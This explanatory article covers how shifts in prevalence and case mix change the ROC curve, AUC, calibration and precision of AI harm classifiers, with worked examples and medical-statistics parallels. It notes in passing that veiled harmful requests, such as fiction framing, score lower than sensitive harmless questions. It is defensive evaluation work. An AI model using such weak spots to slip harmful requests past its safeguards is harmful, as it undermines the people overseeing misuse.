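# Case-mix shift and the ROC curve of AI harm classifiers: why a benchmark AUC may not hold in deployment

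## What do the ROC curve, the AUC and case mix mean for a harm classifier?

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation is to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models to the public run such classifiers alongside the main model to catch requests for help with weapons, malware and similar harms. Developers often summarize a classifier's quality by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. They measure it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of cases already labeled harmful or harmless. An AUC of 1 means that every harmful case scores above every harmless one, and an AUC of 0.5 means that the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones no better than chance.

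The AUC depends on both the classifier and the cases it is tested on. A classifier whose weights never change could have an AUC of 0.95 on a benchmark and 0.85 on the prompts that users send. The drop could mean that the classifier learned something that does not hold for the new prompts, or that it works as well as before but the harmful and harmless prompts are now harder to tell apart. The AUC alone does not show which explanation is right. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for diagnostic tests and risk models, which doctors often use on patients unlike the ones in the original study. Much of the vocabulary comes from them, including "case mix", their term for the make-up of a group of patients.

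### From a score to a decision

To use the scores, the operator picks an operating threshold. When a case scores above it, the system blocks the request, flags it for review or reroutes it to another model.

Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 has harm classifiers for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a safeguarded biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. When a classifier detects either, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. At launch, the classifier flagged almost all biology queries, including harmless ones. Anthropic accepted this because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026, it introduced a retrained classifier that cut these reroutings by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

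Harm classifiers come in several designs. A guard model is a separate language model that classifies the text. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that takes as input the internal states the main model already computes while processing the prompt, so it adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a combination of the two, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and sends those with middling scores to a larger model. The design hardly matters for the ROC curve, because we can draw the curve from just a score for each case and whether the case is actually harmful.

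Live traffic arrives without labels, so developers assemble test sets from material whose status they already know or can check by hand. The benchmark in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) is typical. It has 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Merging two closely related datasets leaves 17, of which six contain only malicious samples, five only benign ones, and six a mixture. A nearly even split supplies plenty of malicious and benign cases, but it is very unlikely to resemble the traffic of a general-purpose assistant, where most people want help with things like code, homework or cooking.

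### Two distributions and one curve

The ROC curve comes entirely from two distributions of scores, one for the harmful cases and one for the harmless. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, set out the notation for patients who do or do not have a medical event, and it carries over directly. Let F₁(s) be the share of harmful cases that score s or lower, and F₀(s) the share of harmless cases that score s or lower. With the threshold at s, two rates follow:

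- The true positive rate, TPR = 1 − F₁(s), is the share of harmful cases that score above the threshold. Medical papers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning papers often call it recall.
- The false positive rate, FPR = 1 − F₀(s), is the share of harmless cases that score above the threshold. It equals one minus what medical papers call specificity.

A low threshold makes both rates high, and a high threshold makes both low. The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. As a formula, with t standing for the false positive rate,

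ROC(t) = 1 − F₁(F₀⁻¹(1 − t)).

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Suppose the operator will tolerate a false positive rate of 1%, so t = 0.01. The threshold is then F₀⁻¹(0.99), the score that 99% of harmless cases do not exceed. F₁ at that score is the share of harmful cases at or below the threshold, and one minus that share is the TPR. The false positive rate is a share of harmless cases only, and the TPR is a share of harmful cases only, so a change in how common harm is does not by itself move the curve.

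An operator who shifts the threshold moves along the curve, reducing one type of error but increasing the other. A better classifier has a higher curve. The two changes are easy to confuse from outside, because an 85% drop in reroutings could come from a higher threshold alone, which would miss more harm, or from scores that separate the classes better. Anthropic attributes its drop to better discrimination between benign and dual-use queries (those that could serve good or bad ends), after new rules and new training data, and reports checking that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content. This could not have been determined from the number of reroutings, which includes both true and false positives.

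### The AUC as a count of pairs

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a harm classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This interpretation holds whatever the shapes of the two score distributions. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the AUC to radiologists as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. Medical papers often call the same quantity the c-statistic.

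That makes it possible to compute an AUC by hand. Suppose a classifier has scored six prompts:

| Prompt | Class | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a nerve-agent recipe | harmful | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Request for working ransomware | harmful | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Request for a poison, presented as a scene in a novel | harmful | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Student's question on how nerve agents affect the body | harmless | 0.6 | 0.36 |
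| Question about a blood test result | harmless | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Request for a pancake recipe | harmless | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Three harmful and three harmless prompts make nine pairs. Each pair counts 1 point if the harmful prompt has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. The nerve-agent recipe and the ransomware request each outscore all three harmless prompts, which gives six points. The poison in the novel outscores the blood test and the pancakes but not the student's question, which adds two. The AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

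The area under the ROC curve is also 8/9. With the threshold just under 0.7, the classifier flags two of the three harmful prompts and no harmless ones, so the curve rises from the origin to a TPR of 2/3 while the FPR is still 0. When the threshold drops below 0.6, the classifier also flags the student's harmless question, and the FPR rises to 1/3. Below 0.4, it flags the last harmful prompt and the TPR reaches 1, where it stays as the classifier flags the remaining harmless prompts. The area is one strip of width 1/3 and height 2/3 plus another of width 2/3 and height 1, or 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9.

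The only misranked pair consists of a veiled harmful request and a legitimate question on a dangerous subject. That pair would be harder for any classifier to rank than a request about nerve agents and one about pancakes. An AUC is an average over easy and hard pairs, and whoever assembles the benchmark decides how many of each it contains.

### Calibration, which the curve cannot register

Counting pairs uses only the order of the scores. The count is the same whether the ransomware request scored 0.7 or 0.61, as long as it scored higher than the student's question. But the size of the scores matters to anyone who wants to read them as probabilities.

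A classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies. For example, 20% of the cases with a score of 0.2 are harmful, and the same holds for every other score. Sadatsafavi and colleagues write this as P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p, where Y = 1 here means that the case is harmful. They call it moderate calibration, to distinguish it from weaker and stronger versions.

Suppose a calibrated classifier's scores are squared. Squaring numbers between 0 and 1 makes them smaller but keeps their order, as the last column of the table shows. Every pair is ranked as before, so the AUC is still 8/9. The whole ROC curve is also unchanged, because a threshold of 0.25 on the squared scores selects exactly the prompts that a threshold of 0.5 selected before. However, the scores are no longer calibrated. If 200 of the 1,000 prompts that used to score 0.2 are harmful, their new score of 0.04, read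 as a probability, would imply only 40. An operator who left the threshold at 0.5 would also get different decisions, since the ransomware request now scores 0.49 and would pass.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

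A classifier can also be well calibrated but useless. If 2% of all prompts are harmful and a classifier gives every prompt a score of 0.02, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 because its scores don't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A benchmark AUC measures only discrimination (how well the scores separate the classes), so calibration needs a separate check.

### Case mix

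Medical authors define case mix in slightly different ways. Sadatsafavi and colleagues use it for the distribution of the predictor variables, which are the patient characteristics that go into the model. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) distinguishes a shift in those characteristics from a shift in how common the outcome is. Which of the two it counts as a case-mix shift depends on whether the model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects. For harm classifiers, the most useful definition is a broad one that covers both the share of cases that are harmful and the share of each kind of harmful and harmless case.

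The first component is the prevalence, the share of all cases that are harmful. The second is defined using strata. A stratum is one kind of case within the harmful or the harmless class, such as veiled requests or legitimate chemistry questions. Test sets often have strata built in. For example, Kramár and colleagues collected ordinary user traffic separately from "hard negatives", their term for harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They also separated plain attack requests from conversations that turn malicious only after several turns.

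Prevalence and strata can change independently. The figures below are invented, and each column describes 1,000 prompts:

| Kind of prompt | Benchmark | Only the prevalence changes | Only the kinds change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 400 | 16 | 100 |
| Harmful, veiled | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Harmless, everyday | 450 | 882 | 250 |
| Harmless, on a dangerous subject | 50 | 98 | 250 |
| Prevalence | 50% | 2% | 50% |

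In the third column, harmful prompts have become rare, but four in five of them are still plain and nine in ten harmless prompts are still everyday ones, so F₁ and F₀ are unchanged. In the last column, the prevalence is the same, but veiled requests now make up much of the harmful class and awkward questions much of the harmless class. This changes F₁ and F₀, so the ROC curve can change too.

In deployment, harm will usually be rarer than on the benchmark, and the kinds of case will usually differ too, depending on who uses the product. A tool for laboratory staff attracts far more legitimate questions about pathogens than a general chat app does. Harmful cases also change because people who want forbidden help adapt. Anthropic notes that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The form of a case can differ as well. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched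 models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, which a benchmark of short typed prompts doesn't contain.

A classifier's ROC curve depends partly on where the evaluator draws the line between harmful and harmless requests. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited use (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use (writing exploits), low-risk dual use (scanning publicly accessible systems) and benign use (debugging). Security professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day, and whether a given request is legitimate depends on who is asking and with what authorization, which the text may not reveal. Anthropic expects to block that category on Fable 5 for now. An evaluator who labels by the blocking policy would put an authorized tester's high-risk dual-use request in the harmful class, while one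 who labels by actual intent would put it in the harmless class. The same classifier scores would then give two different ROC curves.

The other choice is how finely to divide the strata. "Veiled requests" could be one stratum or several, such as fiction, role play and coded language. If users invent a disguise that is new to the classifier, an evaluator with one broad stratum will see worse performance on a familiar kind of case, while an evaluator with fine strata will see a new kind of case in the mix.

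## Does the ROC curve change when harmful requests become rarer?

If half of a benchmark's requests are harmful but only one in a thousand live requests is, harmful requests are 500 times as common in the benchmark. This difference alone does not change the ROC curve. It does change the fraction of flagged requests that are harmful and the probability of harm that corresponds to a given score. Whether prevalence ever changes on its own is harder to say, and depends partly on what the label "harmful" records.

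### Why rarity alone leaves the curve in place

A prevalence shift is a change in the share of harmful cases while the cases inside each class keep the same distribution. Write X for the prompt, s(X) for its score and Y for the label, with Y = 1 for harmful and Y = 0 for harmless. A prevalence shift changes P(Y = 1) but not P(X | Y), the distribution of prompts within a class. The score depends only on the prompt, so the distribution of scores within each class also stays the same. At any threshold τ,

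TPR(τ) = P(s(X) > τ | Y = 1) and FPR(τ) = P(s(X) > τ | Y = 0).

Neither expression contains P(Y = 1), so every threshold gives the same point as before. The ROC curve and its AUC therefore stay the same. The proof requires only that both classes still occur, because the TPR is undefined without harmful cases.

In the previous section's table, a pure prevalence shift cut the harmful prompts from 400 plain and 100 veiled to 16 plain and 4 veiled. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of the plain prompts and 70% of the veiled ones. It then catches 380 + 70 = 450 of 500 on the benchmark, a TPR of 0.9. After the shift, we should expect it to catch 15.2 + 2.8 = 18 of 20, also a TPR of 0.9. A TPR measured on 20 cases will be much noisier than one measured on 500, but it estimates the same quantity.

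### A flag means less when harm is rare

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (medical papers call it the positive predictive value). Unlike the TPR and the FPR, it mixes the two classes. With π for the prevalence,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Take a classifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01, and give it 100,000 prompts:

| Prevalence | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
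|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

At the same point on the same ROC curve, a flag is almost always right on the benchmark but wrong eleven times out of twelve at a prevalence of 0.1%. The odds that a flagged case is harmful equal the odds before the flag multiplied by TPR/FPR, which is 90 here. On the benchmark, even odds become 90 to 1. At 0.1% prevalence, odds of 1 to 999 become 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11.

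The last three rows match an example in Ho, Khushu and Raza's *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) of a hypothetical defence against impostors on calls and in messages. They also consider a stronger defence with an FPR of 0.1%, which raises precision at a prevalence of 0.1% to 47.4%. They warn that an FPR measured on deliberately difficult benign cases may be higher than on typical traffic, so estimates of precision should reflect the deployment's own benign traffic. Because operators rarely know the prevalence precisely, the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences.

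Accuracy, the share of all cases a classifier gets right, instead rises from 94.5% in the first row to 99.0% at a prevalence of 0.1%. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.9% at that prevalence. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider it generally meaningless to compare accuracies directly across samples with different prevalences.

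An evaluator can oversample harmful conversations and still estimate rates for live traffic by weighting the sample. Berlin and Swanda (2026) did this at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. For each harm category, they took 200 conversations that their system flagged as suspect and 1,000 that it classified as clearly negative, then weighted each group by its share of the full population.

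### Correcting the scores for a new prevalence

Calibration does not survive a prevalence shift, but there is a simple repair. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt x is harmful are

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)].

A prevalence shift leaves the first bracket alone, because it contains only distributions within a class. The second bracket, the prior odds, changes. So if p is a calibrated score at the old prevalence π, the calibrated score p′ at the new prevalence π′ satisfies

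p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

The new odds that a prompt is harmful equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of new to old prior odds. When prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%, that ratio is 1/999. A prompt with a score of 0.9 had odds of 9 to 1 and now has odds of 9 to 999, which is a probability of 0.9%. For a score of 0.99, the new probability is 9%.

Like squaring the scores in the previous section, the correction leaves the ROC curve unchanged but can greatly change which requests are flagged. To flag requests that are more likely harmful than not, an operator would use a threshold of 0.5 on the benchmark but 0.999 on uncorrected scores in live traffic.

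The formula works only if the old scores were calibrated. Classifiers often produce overconfident probabilities, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes, and these need calibrating first. Suppose a classifier gives 0.99 to a group of prompts of which 90% are harmful on the benchmark, an error of nine percentage points. After the correction, the group's score is 9% when the true rate is 0.9%, so the classifier overstates the risk tenfold. Any method that treats uncorrected scores as probabilities has the same kind of problem, including the model-based ROC curve discussed later.

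Correcting for prevalence in this way also assumes that the TPR and FPR carry over to the new population, as Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) show in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*. They doubt that this is usually true. In their example, roughly modeled on a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, a patient falls ill if a required cause is present together with either the variant or an alternative cause. All three become more common in the new population, and the prevalence of the disease rises from 10.9% to 17.6%. Among people with the variant, the true risk rises from 30% to 40%. The prevalence correction gives 42.9%, which is too high but much closer than the old figure of 30%. Another method, which assumes that all three causes became more common by the same odds ratio, gives 38.2%. No method was best in all of their simulations.

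### Golf, epidemics and phone fraud

Machine-learning researchers argued in 2005 over the same assumption, that the ROC curve does not change when the classes become more or less common. Many of them had recommended ROC analysis for this reason. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, urged caution when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies may change at different rates, or when the class causally depends on the attributes that the classifier uses.

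Their example was a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and they have no other plans. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each condition holds independently on half of all days, and that a classifier predicts golf whenever the weather is pleasant. The golfer plays on 25% of days, and the classifier correctly predicts all of them. A third of the remaining days are pleasant, so the FPR is 33%.

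Suppose golf now falls to 5% of days. If this is because the golfer is free only 10% of the time, pleasant days without golf become common and the FPR rises to 47%. If it is because the weather is pleasant only 10% of the time, the FPR falls to 5%. The classifier and the new prevalence are the same in both cases, but the ROC curve gets worse in the first and better in the second, so we can't predict the direction of the change from prevalence alone.

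Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted this for domains like golf, where the attributes cause the class, but replied that in many other domains the class causes the attributes. For example, an infection causes fever and coughing. As an epidemic spreads, more people are infected, but unless the organism mutates, infected people should show the same symptoms in the same proportions. Their other example is a fluorescent tube factory where aging heating elements produce more badly coated tubes, but the bad tubes look the same as before. In such domains P(X | Y) can stay fixed while the prevalence changes, which is all the proof above requires.

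Fawcett and Flach's last example is the closest to AI misuse, and it supports Webb and Ting. In mobile phone fraud, the class also determines the attributes, since a fraudster's calls differ from those of the account's owner. But the legitimate users include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies, and the fraudsters may have subgroups too. If fraud doubles because one kind of fraudster becomes more common, the mix of calls within the fraud class changes, and the TPR may change with it. Fawcett and Flach conceded that this is "indeed problematic for ROC curves". The two sides agreed on the mathematics and differed mainly over how much it should worry people who use ROC curves. Fawcett and Flach thought it impossible to say which kind of domain is more common.

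### Adding calibration to the causal picture

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, by Wouter van Amsterdam of University Medical Center Utrecht, applies the same distinction to medicine and adds calibration. It starts from the principle that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. Cholesterol should damage arteries in the same way at a general practice and at a specialist hospital, even if the hospital sees more patients with high cholesterol. Van Amsterdam therefore defines a case-mix shift as a change in the distribution of the cause, with the mechanism held fixed. What that does to a classifier depends on which variable is the cause:

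| Causal structure | Medical example | AUC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the features | A heart attack under way causes chest pain | Stable | Changes |
| The features cause the label | Age and cholesterol contribute to a later heart attack | Changes | Stable |
| A third factor causes both | Smoking causes yellow fingers and lung cancer | Not safe | Not safe |

Diagnosis mostly has the structure in the top row of the table, and prognosis, the prediction of a future outcome, mostly has the structure in the row below. Two theorems support the table. The theorem for diagnosis is the invariance result proved earlier. If P(X | Y) stays fixed, so do the TPR and FPR at every threshold, and therefore the AUC.

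The theorem for prognosis covers a shift in which the mix of inputs changes but P(Y | X) stays fixed, which machine-learning papers call a covariate shift. A model that gives every input its true probability remains perfectly calibrated after such a shift, as long as every kind of input in the new setting also occurred in the old one. This is because the model's error is zero for each input, so its average error is zero however the inputs are weighted.

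The condition is stricter than calibration as defined in the previous section, which required only that the average harm rate at each score match the score. Suppose a classifier gives 0.2 both to a kind of fiction request that is harmful 30% of the time and to a kind of chemistry question that is harmful 10% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the score is calibrated. If chemistry questions grow to three quarters of the prompts scored 0.2, only 15% of those prompts are harmful and the score is too high, although neither kind of prompt has changed.

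Why the AUC moves in the prognostic case is less obvious. Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, derives it from the spread of risks in a population. If a perfectly calibrated model's risks are spread evenly between a and b, with mean m,

AUC = ½ + (b − a) / (12 m (1 − m)).

This gives an AUC of 0.668 for risks between 0 and 2%, but 0.507 for risks between 49% and 51%, an equally wide range. In the low-risk population, some people are many times more likely to fall ill than others, while in the other population everyone has about a 50% chance. The model's risk estimates are equally correct for both populations. So when the features cause the label, a rarer outcome can come with a higher AUC.

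Van Amsterdam's simulation compares a screening clinic, a general practice and a hospital. In the diagnostic half, test values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 1 for sick patients. Only the prevalence differs between settings, at 20%, 33% and 50%. Ranking patients by the test value gives an AUC of about 0.76 in all three, but a model trained at the screening clinic underestimates the probability of disease at the hospital. In the prognostic half, the simulation assigns each patient a risk, and the outcome then occurs with that probability. The distribution of risks differs between settings, with means of 9%, 33% and 33%, so the general practice and the hospital differ only in how widely the risks are spread. In this half, calibration holds across settings but the AUC changes. Because the simulation assumes the causal structure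 in each half, it illustrates the theorems but can't show how often real data follow them.

### The evidence from cardiovascular models

Van Amsterdam tested the theory on real data from a published review of cardiovascular prediction models. If the theory is right, the AUC should vary more between settings for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. The review had the necessary figures for 1,170 validations of 342 models on patients outside the original study. He measured each change in AUC relative to the original model's margin over chance, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as a 20% loss (0.06 out of 0.30). The variance of these changes was about 8.2 times larger for prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

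The result is in the expected direction, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models. The F-test used for the comparison also treats validations as independent, although many share a model, so the interval is probably too narrow.

The review also had no usable calibration figures, so it couldn't test the theory's predictions about calibration. This weakens its evidence about AUC too. Van Amsterdam points out that when both AUC and calibration stay the same, the settings probably didn't differ meaningfully, and that a stable AUC is better evidence of robustness when calibration has changed. Without calibration figures, we can't rule out that the 16 diagnostic validations took place in hospitals much like the original ones.

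Few medical models fit one row of the table perfectly, either. A diagnostic model may use both age, which can cause the disease, and symptoms, which the disease causes. Van Amsterdam also acknowledges that reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, a pattern related to the spectrum effect, in which the kinds of patient within each class change.

### Is harm a cause of the text or a judgement on it?

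For harm classifiers, the causal direction between label and text depends on the label. "The user means harm" describes an intent that exists before the prompt and shapes its wording, whereas "the text breaks the policy" is a judgement someone makes after reading it. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) sorts language tasks by the order of events and lists intent classification among those that can run in either direction. The intent causes the text if writers state their intent and then write, but the annotation is an effect of the text if other people read it and label the intent.

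By this criterion, many labels that look like intent labels are judgements on text. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 1,275 difficult prompts and asked annotators to infer what the user wanted from the prompt alone. The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Their labels matched the source dataset's labels only 72% of the time. People would presumably agree more on everyday traffic, since these prompts were difficult by design. Still, a benchmark like this records a reader's guess about intent, which may differ from the user's actual intent.

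When the label records a user's true intent and malicious users become a smaller share of the total, the AUC holds as long as malicious and ordinary users each keep writing as they did before. The scores still need the prior-odds correction. But it is a strong assumption that neither group will change what or how they write. The TPR falls if more malicious users learn to disguise their requests, and the FPR rises if more ordinary users ask about pathogens.

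With a policy label, harm becomes rarer because people send different prompts. If the rule and the annotators stay the same, a prompt that 90% of annotators would call a violation will still be called one by 90% of them, however rarely it is sent. An operator who applied the prior-odds correction here would lower a correct score of 0.9 to less than 0.01. The AUC can rise or fall, depending on how many borderline prompts arrive. Ferrao and colleagues selected prompts to which an ensemble of classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. If a perfectly calibrated classifier's scores were spread evenly over that range, its AUC would be 0.60 by Stern's formula, compared with 0.83 if they were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

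The way an evaluator samples the benchmark can make the direction of causation irrelevant. Suppose a company labels a random sample of its own traffic, keeps every harmful case and discards most of the harmless ones at random. The benchmark then differs from the traffic only in prevalence, whichever way the causation runs, so its ROC curve carries over and the prior-odds correction is the right one. Fawcett and Flach defend ROC curves for this kind of sampling in both causal directions. The curve may not carry over if the benchmark takes its attacks from one collection and its harmless prompts from another.

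A company can also change its policy on what counts as harmful. Berlin and Swanda define separate labels for intent and content in each harm category. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harassing intent even if the model refuses, while a user who asks for a summary of a public forum thread may innocently receive harassing content. Both labels come from reading the whole conversation and depend on the written definition. When Berlin and Swanda compared definitions of non-violent crime on 392 conversations, the labels from two definitions differed on 20.9% to 58.7% of conversations, depending on the pair. For hate speech, a narrower category, the range was 0.3% to 2%. A company that rewrites a broad definition changes P(Y | X), so the theorem about calibration no longer applies.

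In the remaining case, a third factor affects both the text and the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from product reviews. Books may attract more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers may be more likely to mark a review as helpful. A model can then learn to associate positive reviews with helpfulness, and it may do worse where the share of books differs.

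For a harm classifier, the platform or the user group can take the place of the product. Suppose a chat app and a tool for security professionals each receive 1,000 requests, two of which come from people who mean harm. All four of these people ask for a working exploit, as do eight other users of the chat app and 198 other users of the security tool. A classifier that flags every exploit request and nothing else has a TPR of 1 on both platforms, but its FPR is 0.8% on the chat app and 20% on the security tool. A flagged request has a 20% chance of being malicious on the app and a 1% chance on the tool. The ROC curve and the calibration both differ between the platforms, although the prevalence of harm is 0.2% on each.

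## How does a different mix of cases change the ROC curve of the same classifier?

At the end of the previous section, the same classifier had different ROC curves on a chat app and a security tool because their harmless users asked for different things. When the mix of cases changes like this, we can calculate the new AUC from how well the classifier separates each kind of harmful prompt from each kind of harmless one.

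### An average over pairs of strata

Suppose the harmful and harmless prompts are each divided into strata. Harmful stratum i makes up a share aᵢ of the harmful prompts, and harmless stratum j makes up a share bⱼ of the harmless prompts. Let Aᵢⱼ be the AUC for that pair of strata alone. This is the probability that a random prompt from harmful stratum i scores higher than a random prompt from harmless stratum j, with a tie counting as half.

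Now draw one harmful and one harmless prompt at random. The draws are independent, so the probability that they come from strata i and j is aᵢ × bⱼ. In that case, the harmful prompt scores higher with probability Aᵢⱼ. Adding up over all pairs of strata gives

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ Aᵢⱼ.

The weights aᵢbⱼ add up to 1, so the overall AUC is a weighted average of the pair AUCs. The pair AUCs depend on the classifier and on what the prompts in each stratum look like, while the weights depend only on the mix. Prevalence does not appear in the formula because aᵢ and bⱼ are shares within a class.

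The six prompts in the first section provide a check. Two of the three harmful prompts were plain and one was veiled. Two of the three harmless prompts were everyday ones and one was on a dangerous subject. Three of the four pair AUCs are 1. The fourth compares the veiled request with the question on a dangerous subject. It is 0 and has a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the overall AUC is 8/9, as before. If veiled requests made up two thirds of the harmful prompts and questions on dangerous subjects made up two thirds of the harmless ones, that weight would be 4/9 and the AUC would drop to 5/9, even though each kind of prompt kept its score.

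*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) derives the formula for two groups of patients. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* takes the idea to its limit by treating each case as its own stratum. The AUC is an average over pairs of cases rather than over individual cases, so a share of it can be attributed to each pair.

The rest of the ROC curve also depends on the mix. At any threshold, the overall TPR is the average of the harmful strata's TPRs, weighted by aᵢ, and the overall FPR is the average of the harmless strata's FPRs, weighted by bⱼ.

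### A worked example with four strata

Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each stratum. The mean is 0 for everyday harmless prompts, 2 for sensitive but harmless ones, 2.5 for veiled harmful ones and 4 for blatant harmful ones. These scores are not probabilities, but the ROC curve depends only on their order. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the pair AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between their means and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

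| | Everyday harmless | Sensitive but harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant harmful | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Veiled harmful | 0.961 | 0.638 |

The classifier is excellent at three of the four comparisons. It ranks a veiled request above a sensitive question only 64% of the time. The overall AUC depends on how often that comparison comes up:

| Setting | Veiled share of harmful prompts | Sensitive share of harmless prompts | AUC |
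|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 10% | 10% | 0.984 |
| General traffic | 80% | 2% | 0.963 |
| Specialist service | 80% | 50% | 0.832 |
| Hard benchmark | 90% | 80% | 0.726 |

The AUC for the easy benchmark is 0.81 × 0.998 + 0.09 × 0.921 + 0.09 × 0.961 + 0.01 × 0.638 = 0.984. The other rows use the same four pair AUCs with different weights.

The AUC drops only slightly from the easy benchmark to general traffic because two larger changes partly offset each other. With 80% veiled requests and the benchmark's harmless prompts, the AUC would be 0.941. But general traffic has few sensitive questions, which raises the AUC to 0.963. A stable AUC therefore doesn't prove that the mix has stayed the same.

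In the specialist service, changing only the harmful prompts lowers the AUC by 0.043, and changing only the harmless ones lowers it by 0.040. Changing both lowers it by 0.152, almost twice the sum, because the difficult pairs are those that match a veiled request with a sensitive question. Their share of all pairs is the share of veiled requests among harmful prompts multiplied by the share of sensitive questions among harmless ones. It is 1% on the easy benchmark, 8% or 5% after one of the changes, and 40% after both. An evaluator who tested the classifier separately on harder attacks and harder benign prompts would see two modest losses and could easily miss the large one.

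The hard benchmark shows that the AUC can also be higher in deployment than in testing. A developer who saw an AUC of 0.726 on that benchmark might reject the classifier, although it would reach 0.963 on general traffic. Evaluators build benchmarks like this on purpose. Ferrao and colleagues, for example, kept only prompts that an ensemble of classifiers scored as uncertain. Such a benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses, but its AUC is a poor predictor of the AUC in an app where most people ask for recipes and help with code.

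The AUC here is an average, so no mix of these four strata can move it outside the range of the numbers being averaged, which is 0.638 to 0.998. If a large sample of live traffic gave an AUC of 0.60, a different mix of the same strata could not explain it. The prompts within some stratum must have changed, or a new kind of prompt must have arrived. The formula does not show how large such changes might be. The effect of the mix at a fixed operating threshold needs a separate calculation, which comes later.

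### Which classifier is better can depend on the mix

Suppose a second classifier has mean scores of 0, 0.75, 2 and 2.75 for the same four strata. It is worse than the first at separating blatant harm from everyday prompts (an AUC of 0.974 against 0.998), but much better at separating veiled requests from sensitive questions (0.812 against 0.638). The first classifier has the higher AUC on the easy benchmark (0.984 against 0.963) and on general traffic, but the second has the higher AUC in the specialist service (0.883 against 0.832). A company that chose by the easy benchmark would pick the worse classifier for its specialist customers.

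*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) studies AUROC comparisons when the strata are groups that contain both classes, such as platforms or types of user. A group's shares of the harmful and harmless prompts then can't change separately. Suppose 0.1% of prompts on a chat app are harmful and 0.5% on a security tool. If the tool grows from 10% to 50% of a company's traffic, its share of the harmless prompts rises from about 10% to 50%, and its share of the harmful ones from 36% to 83%. Overall prevalence also rises, from 0.14% to 0.30%.

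The paper also points out that one classifier can have a higher AUC than another within each of two groups but a lower AUC on the combined population. This can happen because the overall AUC includes pairs with the harmful case from one group and the harmless case from the other, which the within-group AUCs leave out. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) makes a similar point about a single model, which can rank cases well inside every cluster but have a poor overall AUC because its scores are inconsistent between clusters.

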